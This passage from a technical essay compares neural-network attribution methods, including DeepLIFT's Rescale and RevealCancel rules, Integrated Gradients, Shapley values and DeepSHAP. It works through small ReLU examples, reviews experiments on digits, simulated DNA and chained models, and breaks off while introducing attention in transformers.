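The gradient of zero at saturation is correct for a small change, since lowering $i_1$ slightly from 1 leaves the output at 1. DeepLIFT's score of 0.5 measures how much of the output's rise from its reference value is attributed to $i_1$. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of score local and the second global. They suggest using local scores to find out how to change an input to get a desired output, for example when constructing adversarial inputs, which are altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong.

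Gradient times input falls between the two because it multiplies a local rate by the full distance from zero. This assumes that the slope at the actual input holds all the way back to zero. Extrapolating that slope gives an output of −10 at zero in the threshold example with $x = 10.01$, and an output of 1 at the reference in the saturation example. The real output is 0 in both cases. The scores are reliable only if the network is nearly linear over the whole distance.

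Suppose a DNA sequence has two binding sites, either of which is enough to produce the prediction. DeepLIFT is more useful than a gradient for finding the patterns behind that prediction, because it gives both sites a score. But its scores could easily mislead someone choosing a single mutation to switch the prediction off. A score of 0.5 seems to mean that removing the site would lower the output by 0.5, when removing either site alone would leave the prediction on.

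### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients also explains the whole difference from the reference, but gets there by averaging gradients:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the reference to the input.

In the running example, $z_1$ rises steadily from −1 to 2, so it is negative for the first third of the path and positive afterwards. The gradient for $x_1$ is −1 while the first ReLU is off and 2 once it is on, which averages to $\tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(2) = 1$. The gradient for $x_2$ is 1 and then 4, which averages to 3. Multiplying these averages by the input differences, 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, gives scores of 2 and 3, the same as DeepLIFT's.

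The same holds for any network with one hidden layer and a weighted sum as its output. Along the straight line, each $z$ moves at a constant speed from its reference value to its actual value. The average slope of its nonlinearity is then the change in $f(z)$ divided by the change in $z$, which is the Rescale ratio. The other factors in the gradient are fixed weights, so they don't affect the averaging.

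With more layers this argument breaks down, because a unit in the second hidden layer needn't move at a constant speed or even in one direction. Sundararajan and colleagues provide a network that shows the effect:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The network's output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). The inner ReLU for $x_1$ has an input that rises from −1 to 2 and an output that rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. DeepLIFT therefore gives $x_1$ a score of $3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 = 2$ and $x_2$ a score of −1.

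However, as the inputs move from the reference to their actual values, the outer ReLU's input first falls to −1/3, because $x_2$ takes effect before $x_1$ passes its threshold. It returns to zero only at the halfway point, so the output depends on the inputs only in the second half of the path. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns $3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$ to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. DeepLIFT doesn't account for the dip because it uses only the two endpoints.

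Ancona and colleagues nevertheless found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their correlation tests, except on networks that multiply activations together. DeepLIFT is also much faster. According to the Kundaje Lab notes, this speed matters most when each example has several references, because Integrated Gradients has to repeat all its steps for each reference.

### Two networks that compute the same function

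Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to DeepLIFT, which they make by writing the network $g$ in another way:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The only change is that the network now subtracts the 1 after the inner ReLU instead of before it. If $x_1$ is at least 1, this makes no difference. If $x_1$ is below 1, the outer ReLU's input can't be positive in either version, so both output 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input.

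DeepLIFT scores them differently. In $f$, the inner ReLUs pass $x_1$ and $x_2$ through unchanged, and the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 at its input and from 0 to 1 at its output. Its multiplier is 1/2, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. These are the scores from all the methods so far:

| Method | Scores on $f$ | Scores on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Occlusion | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
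| Shapley values | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, and they argue that every attribution method should have it. Attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and that definition doesn't involve how the network is built. If a network has more parameters than it needs, training could produce either of two versions of the same function, and the scores would then depend on which version it happened to produce. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that scores from a method without this property may reflect unimportant features of a model's structure instead of its decisions.

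They trace the problem to the chain rule, which they say fails for ratios of finite differences. This claim is too broad, because the rule holds exactly along a single chain of quantities, where the intermediate differences cancel. It fails where several inputs meet in one unit, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in the outer ReLU. The ratio there describes the effect of their joint change, but DeepLIFT applies it to each input separately.

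The same objection applies to LRP under some of its rules. On ReLU networks, ε-LRP equals gradient times input, so it gives 3 and −1 for both $f$ and $g$ if it assigns the biases their share of the relevance. If it assigns them none, its scores match DeepLIFT's and differ between the two networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises the same objection for products of activations, where computing $x_1x_2x_3$ as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ instead of $x_1(x_2x_3)$ swaps the LRP scores of $x_1$ and $x_3$.

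The effect can be large. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a classifier for a grid of images in which each output is connected to only one cell, so any score in another cell must be wrong. Adding a linear layer that left the function unchanged moved nearly all the scores assigned by LRP's $z^+$ rule into disconnected cells. This rule passes relevance only to positive contributions. For example, if a network computes the output $x_1$ as $(x_1 + 100x_2) - 100x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1, the rule assigns all the relevance to the term in parentheses and 99% of it then goes to $x_2$, which cannot affect the output.

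DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule passes this test. The multiplier of $x_2$ is $100 - 100 = 0$, because consecutive weighted sums combine as they do in an ordinary gradient. The scores also stay the same if we reorder the units in a layer, or double the weights into a ReLU and halve those out of it. These are the most familiar ways for two ReLU networks to have different weights and compute the same function, so the accident of training that worries Sundararajan and colleagues is a smaller problem for DeepLIFT than it sounds. Their example moves a bias from one side of a ReLU to the other, which is a less routine change.

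Defenders of propagation methods accept that the scores depend on the network's structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents this as a strength, because using that structure makes good explanations possible with one forward and one backward pass. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) proposes countering this dependence by rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it, for example by merging neighbouring linear operations. That helps LRP, but it would not make DeepLIFT's scores for $f$ and $g$ agree, since a ReLU separates the linear operations in both.

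In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) concede that DeepLIFT could give slightly different results for equivalent networks and so may not always be the better choice. In its favor, they cite its speed and its results in their tests. When they scored hidden units of a digit classifier, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule took 14 seconds and their version of Integrated Gradients took 564 seconds with ten steps, although they say better batching would have shortened the Integrated Gradients run. Speed is a fair reason to accept an approximation, but it doesn't answer the objection about equivalent networks. On $g$, DeepLIFT differs from both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values, and I see no reason in the function itself to prefer DeepLIFT's result.

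### How often the failures occur

Saturation and thresholds are easy to construct by hand, but they may be rare in a given network. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on handwritten digits, using each to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, whose removal would turn one digit into another. Integrated Gradients avoids both of the simple failures above, yet its choices worked about as well as those of gradient times input. Poor approximation is unlikely to explain this, because using ten steps instead of five made no difference. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that the two failures are uncommon on these images.

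The later test on hidden units also found little difference between the methods. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje took the tenth of a layer's units that had changed most, reset them to their reference values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457 for the gradient times the difference-from-reference, 454 for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and 458 for Integrated Gradients. In the second layer, all three had an error of about 255. One possible reason is that both tests used an all-black reference of zeros. If the digit network's biases are small compared with its activations, the network is close to the bias-free case, in which the three methods give the same scores.

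The close agreement on digits is not a reliable guide to other networks. In larger networks, ImageNet classifiers with ordinary biases, Hesse and colleagues found that gradient times input differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average. This gap doesn't show which scores are better, and their quality test on the ordinary AlexNet included plain gradients but not gradient times input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje also warn against generalising from their own result, and in most cases they advise against using the gradient times the difference-from-reference because of saturation.

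## Interacting inputs, the RevealCancel rule and Shapley values

The Rescale rule deals with saturation and thresholds, but it can still give a score of zero to an input that the output depends on. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that returns the smaller of two numbers, which takes a single ReLU:

$$o = \min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

At the input (3, 1), the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so the network outputs 3 − 2 = 1. This is 1 more than its output at the reference (0, 0). The ReLU's slope is 1, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 for $i_1$ and 1 for $i_2$, and gradient times input gives scores of 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because the ReLU's input is positive along the whole line from the reference. The Rescale rule also gives these scores, because the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2 and their ratio is 1.

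These scores give $i_1$ no credit, although the output would be 0 if $i_1$ were 0. At (1, 3) the scores are reversed, to 1 and 0. The output is 1 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but all the credit moves abruptly from $i_2$ to $i_1$ between them.

There is a case for giving 0 to $i_1$ and 1 to $i_2$, because $i_2$ is the smaller input and the output can rise only if $i_2$ does. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) divide a network's output into independent effects of single inputs and interactions between several inputs. They require a method to give each independent effect to its own input, and all of each interaction to the inputs that take part in it. Neither input raises the minimum alone, so the minimum consists of one interaction worth 1, and giving all of it to $i_2$ meets both requirements. Deng, Zou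 and colleagues find that the Rescale rule meets these requirements in general.

Shapley values also satisfy symmetry, which requires equal scores for two inputs that have the same effect in every combination. Switching on either input first adds 0 and switching it on second adds 1, so each gets an average of 0.5. The objection to scores of 0 and 1 is therefore that they violate symmetry. Symmetry is a reasonable requirement for a method that explains the whole rise from the reference, because both inputs were zero there and both had to change.

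### How RevealCancel divides a change

The RevealCancel rule keeps the positive and negative contributions to a nonlinearity apart. Let $z'$ be the reference value of the nonlinearity's input, $\Delta z^+$ the sum of all the weighted changes that raise it, and $\Delta z^-$ the sum of those that lower it. The rule divides the change in the output $h = f(z)$ into

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^+) - f(z')\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z' + \Delta z^-)\bigr],$$

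$$\Delta h^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^-) - f(z')\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z' + \Delta z^+)\bigr].$$

The multipliers are $\Delta h^+/\Delta z^+$ for the inputs that pushed up and $\Delta h^-/\Delta z^-$ for those that pushed down. In the minimum example, $i_1$ raises the ReLU's input by 3 and $i_2$ lowers it by 1:

| Part | Effect when added first | Effect when added second | Average |
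|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, +3 | ReLU(3) − ReLU(0) = 3 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(−1) = 2 | 2.5 |
| Negative, −1 | ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(3) = −1 | −0.5 |

The two averages add up to 2, the actual change in the ReLU's output. The network subtracts that output from $i_1$, so the exact Shapley values are 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for $i_1$ and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for $i_2$, and RevealCancel gives the same scores.

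The match occurs because the table is a Shapley calculation with two players, the positive part and the negative part. Two players have only two possible orders, and the rule averages over both. It needs the nonlinearity's output at four points, and the forward passes have already computed two of them. The other two only require evaluating a function of one number, so the network doesn't have to run again. The method takes more arithmetic than the Rescale rule because it adds up positive and negative contributions separately in every layer.

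If all the contributions to a nonlinearity have the same sign, there is only one player and RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale. The capped sum from the discussion of saturation is such a case, and each input still gets 0.5. If a hidden unit's positive and negative parts cancel exactly, its difference-from-reference is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues then use half of each weight for the positive side of the next layer and half for the negative side, because those parts would otherwise receive no score.

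RevealCancel also removes the difference in attributions between $f$ and $g$, the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues built. In $g$, the outer ReLU starts at 0 and receives +2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. In $f$, it starts at −1 and receives +3 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. The two-player calculation gives the Shapley values in both networks, 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$.

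### Local Shapley values and global ones

In the running example, however, RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale, 2 and 3, although the Shapley values are both 2.5. Both inputs raise $z_1$, by 2 and by 1, so the rule treats them as a single player and divides the ReLU's rise of 2 between them in proportion, with 4/3 going to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. A Shapley calculation with the two inputs as separate players gives 1.5 and 0.5, because $x_1$ alone can bring $z_1$ above zero and $x_2$ alone cannot. Multiplying these by the weight of 3 and adding the contributions through $h_2$, −2 and 1, gives 2.5 for each input.

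*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) describes both rules in terms of Shapley values. Rescale treats the nonlinearity's whole input as one player, which makes the exact Shapley value trivial to compute, and passes that value back in proportion to the weighted changes. RevealCancel does the same with two groups. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) generalises this to $K$ groups. Increasing $K$ brings the scores closer to those from treating every input separately, but the computation grows exponentially.

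The boundary between the groups doesn't have to be zero. The 2019 paper tests a variant named RevealCancel-Mean, whose name suggests that it uses the average contribution as the boundary. The test function was

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100),$$

with a reference of zeros and 100 inputs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. Four inputs are few enough to compute exact Shapley values. The variant's average error was much smaller than Rescale's and modestly smaller than that of the original RevealCancel. But the test has only one nonlinearity, so it measures the error from grouping and nothing else.

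More error comes from chaining the local results together. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 1\bigr)$$

at (3, 1), again with (0, 0) as the reference. For the inner ReLU, RevealCancel gives 2.5 and −0.5, as in the minimum example, and these are its exact Shapley values. The outer ReLU has a single input, which rises by 2 while the output rises by 1, so its multiplier is 1/2 and no other value would satisfy summation-to-delta. Each step is exact, yet the result is 1.25 and −0.25, whereas the Shapley values of the whole function are 1.5 and −0.5.

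The cause is that the outer calculation leaves out one possible value of the inner ReLU. When $x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off, the inner ReLU outputs 3 and the network outputs 2. A Shapley calculation for the whole network includes that case, but the outer ReLU's multiplier depends only on the inner ReLU's values in the two real runs, 0 and 2. The resulting rate is wrong for an inner value of 3.

The Rescale rule happens to give exactly 1.5 and −0.5 for this network, so RevealCancel is not always the closer approximation. RevealCancel can also give different results for networks that compute the same function. This network is equivalent to a single ReLU of $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, for which RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5.

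### Noise or cancelled evidence

Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes prefer the Rescale rule even where RevealCancel would be closer to Shapley values. Suppose a unit receives −2 on the reference, so it is off, and the actual input adds 3 and subtracts 2. The unit then receives −1 and stays off. Rescale gives a multiplier of zero and passes nothing back. RevealCancel gives 0.5 to the positive part and −0.5 to the negative part, because the positive part alone would have switched the unit on. Rescale's zero is better if activity below the unit's threshold is noise, since RevealCancel's scores would then be noise too.

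Sometimes the user wants to see the contributions that cancelled out. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that estimates heart attack risk as $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ stands for chest pain and $x_2$ for pain that gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a cardiac cause less likely. The output is 0 for a patient with both symptoms, the same as for a patient with neither. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Rescale all give both symptoms zero, although a doctor would want to know that one had offset the other. In the multilayer perceptrons that Dejl and colleagues analysed, 49% of neurons on average took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect, and they count Rescale among those methods.

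RevealCancel gives 0.45 and −0.45 for this patient. Dejl and colleagues object that these scores still understate the conflict, because without $x_2$ the output would have been 0.9. The objection applies equally to Shapley values, which are exactly the same here. They average over both orders of the inputs, which halves an effect that occurs in only one order. Dejl and colleagues' method, CAFE, tracks positive and negative influences separately and gives biases their own scores.

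The arithmetic is the same whether the cancelled contributions are noise or evidence, so the choice of rule depends on what the units in a layer do. Shrikumar and colleagues reached different conclusions about this in their two 2017 experiments.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The digit classifier had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before its softmax, and classified 99.2% of test images correctly. To turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 157 pixels, starting with those whose score for the original digit most exceeded their score for the target. They measured success by the change in the log-odds between the two classes, which for a softmax is the difference between their logits. They repeated this for 1,000 test images of the original digit.

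DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds more than the other backpropagation methods did. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values at each ReLU, did poorly, perhaps because the discarded values distinguish one class from another.

This test perturbs the image according to the scores, which makes it better evidence than a picture that looks right, but it is still narrow. Erasing a pixel sets it to black, its reference value, so the test only removes ink. The result also depends on how the pixels are ranked rather than on the size of their scores, so a method could rank them well and still be far off about how much each one contributes.

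Lundberg and Lee repeated the conversion from 8 to 3 on 20 images, comparing the original DeepLIFT, the newer version, LIME and KernelSHAP. The methods that came closer to Shapley values did better, which agrees with the result on 1,000 images. However, the comparison was not quite equal, because both versions of DeepLIFT explained a corrected form of the logits, while LIME and KernelSHAP explained the model's output.

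### The experiment with simulated DNA

The other experiment used artificial sequences of 200 letters. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies of the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into random background. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. The network had to predict three labels for each sequence: whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were.

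Because the patterns were planted, we know what good scores should look like. A TAL1 site should score highly for the TAL1 label and near zero for the GATA1 label. For the label that requires both proteins, both kinds of site should score highly, and more highly when the other is present. That label is a logical "and", which is the same as the minimum when the inputs are 0 or 1. So if the weakness in the minimum example matters in trained networks, it should appear here.

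It did appear when Shrikumar and colleagues examined strong TAL1 matches in sequences with both patterns, counting a match as missed if its total score for the "both" label was zero or negative. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale on every layer all missed some matches. DeepLIFT missed none when it used RevealCancel, whether on every layer or only on the fully connected one. Guided Backpropagation times input also missed none, but it gave TAL1 sites positive scores for the GATA1 label, to which they are irrelevant.

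The mixture, with Rescale on the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer, worked best in this experiment. It stayed sensitive to both patterns and produced less noise than RevealCancel on every layer. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional units detect short patterns, so the input to a unit that doesn't fire probably resembles its pattern only by chance. In the fully connected layer, which combines the evidence for the two proteins, cancelled contributions are more likely to be meaningful. This explanation fits the noise example well, but the comparison between the mixture and pure RevealCancel rests on plots of the scores, and the data were simulated.

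RevealCancel's scores for TAL1 sites also fell into distinct tiers, because when a sequence has several copies of the pattern, RevealCancel splits the credit for the protein's presence among them. A biologist who compares scores across sequences could mistake one of these copies for a weak site.

### DeepSHAP and its assumptions

Lundberg and Lee approached the same problem from Shapley values. Their SHAP values start from the average output of the network given the inputs that are present. Two assumptions turn this into something that DeepLIFT can approximate. If the inputs are independent of one another, the absent ones can take values from the data without regard to those present. If the model is also linear, the average output over those values equals the output at their average, so one run replaces many:

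$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}}\bigl[f(z)\bigr] \approx f\bigl(z_S, \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs present and $\bar S$ is the set of inputs absent. The average input on the right-hand side serves as DeepLIFT's reference.

A neural network is useful because it isn't linear, so the second assumption is false. For example, if a ReLU's input is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average output is 0.5, but its output at the average input is 0.

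Lundberg and Lee built DeepSHAP on this. It computes Shapley values for each small component of the network, divides them by the inputs' differences from their averages to get multipliers, and combines the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule. The Shapley values are easy to compute exactly for components such as weighted sums, one-input nonlinearities and max pooling. For a maximum over $M$ inputs, Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm whose running time grows as $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$.

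They illustrate the maximum with three men who take a quiz and together earn the highest of their scores in dollars. The men score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn 5 dollars. Ordinary gradients, which DeepLIFT used for max pooling, assign all 5 dollars to the first man. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because either of the first two men could have earned the first 4 dollars, but only the first man could have earned the fifth. In a survey of 52 people, the answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the other methods.

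### One average reference or many references

Later versions of DeepSHAP drop the average reference. Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that, when absent inputs take their values from a set of $K$ references without regard to the inputs present, the Shapley values are the average of those for each reference alone:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_i(x, x'_k).$$

The proof only requires exchanging two averages. A Shapley value is an average of differences over all orderings of the inputs, and each difference is an average over references, so we can average over orderings first, separately for each reference. This doesn't require a linear model.

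In the running example, the reference (0, 0) gives Shapley values of 2.5 and 2.5, and the reference (1, 0) gives 2 and 4. Their averages, 2.25 and 3.25, are the exact Shapley values for the two references together. DeepLIFT's averages were 2 and 3.5, so each score is off by 0.25. Averaging over references adds no error, but it doesn't remove the error DeepLIFT makes for each reference.

Chen and colleagues called their 2022 version G-DeepSHAP, for generalised DeepSHAP, so results under the name DeepSHAP may come from either a single average reference or many. To show the effect of this choice, they explained an image classifier's predictions for pictures of a black plane, horse and ostrich. With one all-black reference, the dark pixels received little credit, even though they made up the object. With 1,000 random training images as references, the dark pixels received a large share. In a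 separate check, 1,000 references were enough for consistent scores.

The set of references also determines which comparison the scores explain. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When the references came from the general population, his age and sex dominated the scores. When the references were other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. The researchers recommend grouping the data by traits people cannot change, such as age, and taking the references from the matching group.

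### Chains of models

DeepLIFT's chain rule works for any sequence of steps whose contributions add up, even if the steps aren't all in one network. Chen and colleagues use this to explain chains in which one model's output is another's input. They use DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for neural networks, and exact Shapley values for linear models and decision trees, where fast algorithms can compute them.

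Their main example is a bank whose model takes a credit score and a fraud score from other companies. Suppose the credit score is 40 points below its reference value and the bank's model assigns it a contribution of −20. The multiplier is then −20 / −40 = 0.5. If the credit company attributes −30 points to missed payments and −10 to a short credit history, these contribute −15 and −5 to the bank's decision. The bank and the credit company share only contributions, not their models, though they have to agree on the references. KernelSHAP would need to run the whole chain of models, which isn't possible if the companies keep them private.

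Cancellation is a problem here too. If missed payments lower the credit score by 30 and a long history raises it by 30, the score equals its reference. G-DeepSHAP then sets the ratio to zero, so neither fact appears in the applicant's explanation.

### Speed and error

Chen and colleagues compared their method's running time with that of KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders. In one test, a convolutional network extracted features from handwritten digits and a set of decision trees used them to recognise zeros. In another, they explained the bank's chain of models. In a third, they explained a mortality model's errors rather than its predictions. To judge the quality of the explanations, they replaced the inputs with the highest or lowest scores by average values and measured the change in output.

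| Test | Speed of G-DeepSHAP | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | about ten times faster than the others | better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
| Bank's chain of models | several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, and about ten times faster than LIME | competitive with the best methods |
| Errors in predicting mortality | about a hundred times faster than all three | best for negative scores, close to the best for positive |

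The speed-up depends on how many samples the other methods take. According to the preprint *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), each of them used 100,000 samples in the digit test, with 100 reference images. Taking fewer samples could narrow the gap but would give a rougher estimate.

Replacing inputs tests whether a method finds the ones that matter, but it doesn't measure how far the method's scores are from exact Shapley values. With few samples, KernelSHAP can do worse than DeepSHAP in such a test because its estimates are noisy. In 2019, Chen and colleagues suspected this was why DeepSHAP did slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples and IME with 4,000 on an artificial data set with 60 inputs. DeepSHAP's scores don't vary between runs if the references stay the same, but they are biased, whereas the sampling methods get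 closer to the exact values with more samples.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a survey, traces this bias to the chain rule and to the approximations at each layer, the two sources of error in the small networks above. It cites a study in which Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) had a lower bias than DeepLIFT. DASP sends probability distributions through the network instead of single values, and needs many more evaluations of the model than DeepSHAP. Shapley Explanation Networks avoid much of the difficulty by giving each hidden unit only a few inputs, which makes exact local calculations practical, but the network has to be designed that way from the start. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP work with more types of layers than either DASP or Shapley Explanation Networks.

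G-DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues recommend it for finding faults in a model or suggesting hypotheses to investigate further, especially when the model is large. For high-stakes decisions, they advise running a sampling method until it converges or using a model simple enough to interpret directly.

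## Gates, attention and normalisation

DeepLIFT's 2017 rules cover weighted sums and nonlinearities with one input. Many networks also multiply one activation by another. A recurrent network multiplies its memory by a gate, and a transformer multiplies the content of each word by an attention weight. Both often divide activations by their own standard deviation. Shrikumar and colleagues left recurrent networks as an open question, although they expected the method to be especially useful there.

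### Multiplying two activations

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small function:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

For the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0), both ReLUs rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The Rescale multipliers are 2/3 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. If the software replaces only the gradients of the ReLUs, the product keeps its ordinary derivative, which for each factor is the other factor's value at the input, here 2. The scores are then $3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 4$ for $x_2$. They add up to 8, twice the change in the output. The output rises only because both factors rise, and each input gets the full 4, as in occlusion.

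A remedy already existed. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues expand the change in a product $y = ab$ as

$$\Delta y = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b,$$

where $a^0$ and $b^0$ are the reference values. The first term comes from $a$ alone and the second from $b$ alone. The third needs both changes, and the preprint gives half of it to each factor. The multipliers are then

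$$m_a = b^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta b, \qquad m_b = a^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a.$$

Each multiplier is the average of the other factor's two values. In the example both averages are 1, so each input scores 2, for a total of 4. The preprint calls these multipliers only "viable choices", since splitting the third term differently between the inputs would give the same total.

The symmetric rule computes the Shapley values of the product, which is a better argument for the equal split than the fact that the contributions sum to the total. If $a$ changes first, it adds $b^0 \Delta a$, and if it changes second, it adds $b\,\Delta a$. The rule gives $a$ the average of these two amounts. Suppose $a$ rises from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 2 to 5. The product rises by 13, from 2 to 15, of which $a$ gets $2 \cdot 3.5 = 7$ and $b$ gets $3 \cdot 2 = 6$.

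| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary derivative for the product | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT, symmetric product rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

Integrated Gradients also gets the total right but gives $x_1$ a larger share. Along the straight line from the reference, the first ReLU stays at zero for a third of the way, and by then the second has reached 2/3. The second ReLU therefore averages 4/3 instead of 1 while the first rises by 2, so $x_1$ receives $4/3 \times 2 = 8/3$. The product rule uses only the endpoints, so its result doesn't depend on which factor moved earlier.

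### Gates in recurrent networks

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory along. At step $t$ the memory becomes

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new content. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are outputs of sigmoids, so they lie between 0 and 1. They determine how much of the old memory survives and how much of the new content enters.

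As the 2016 preprint argues, DeepLIFT is well suited to gates because a gate that is almost fully open or closed is saturated. The Rescale rule handles the saturation, but the gate's multiplication needs a separate product rule. Ancona and colleagues found that without one, DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with such gates.

Suppose the gate $i_t$ opens from 0.5 to 0.9 and the content rises from 0 to 2. Their product then rises from 0 to 1.8. Ordinary derivatives give the gate $0.4 \cdot 2 = 0.8$ and the content $2 \cdot 0.9 = 1.8$, for a total of 2.6, which is 0.8 too much. The symmetric rule gives the gate $0.4 \cdot 1 = 0.4$ and the content $2 \cdot 0.7 = 1.4$, which add up to the correct 1.8. An excess at one step can build up because the signal passes through another product at every earlier step.

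Researchers working on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use a simpler method: they treat the gate as a constant. The content then gets the whole 1.8 and the gate gets nothing. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work on LSTMs had justified this theoretically and found that it did better than gradient-based methods.

DeepLIFT can't use this solution unchanged, because it divides up a difference in output rather than the output, as LRP does. If the content had risen from 1 to 2 instead, the product would have risen by 1.3, from 0.5 to 1.8. With the gate fixed at 0.9, the content accounts for only 0.9 of that rise. The remaining 0.4 comes from opening the gate on the existing content, so DeepLIFT has to assign it to the gate.

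### Attention

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention heads let each token collect information from the others. For token $j$, a head computes

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{q_{i'j}}},$$

where $x_i$ is the representation of token $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight it receives. The score $q_{ij}$ is itself a product of a "query" computed from token $j$ and a "key" computed from token $i$. A real head also multiplies $x_i$ by fixed weights to get its "value", but this is an ordinary weighted sum and needs no new rule.

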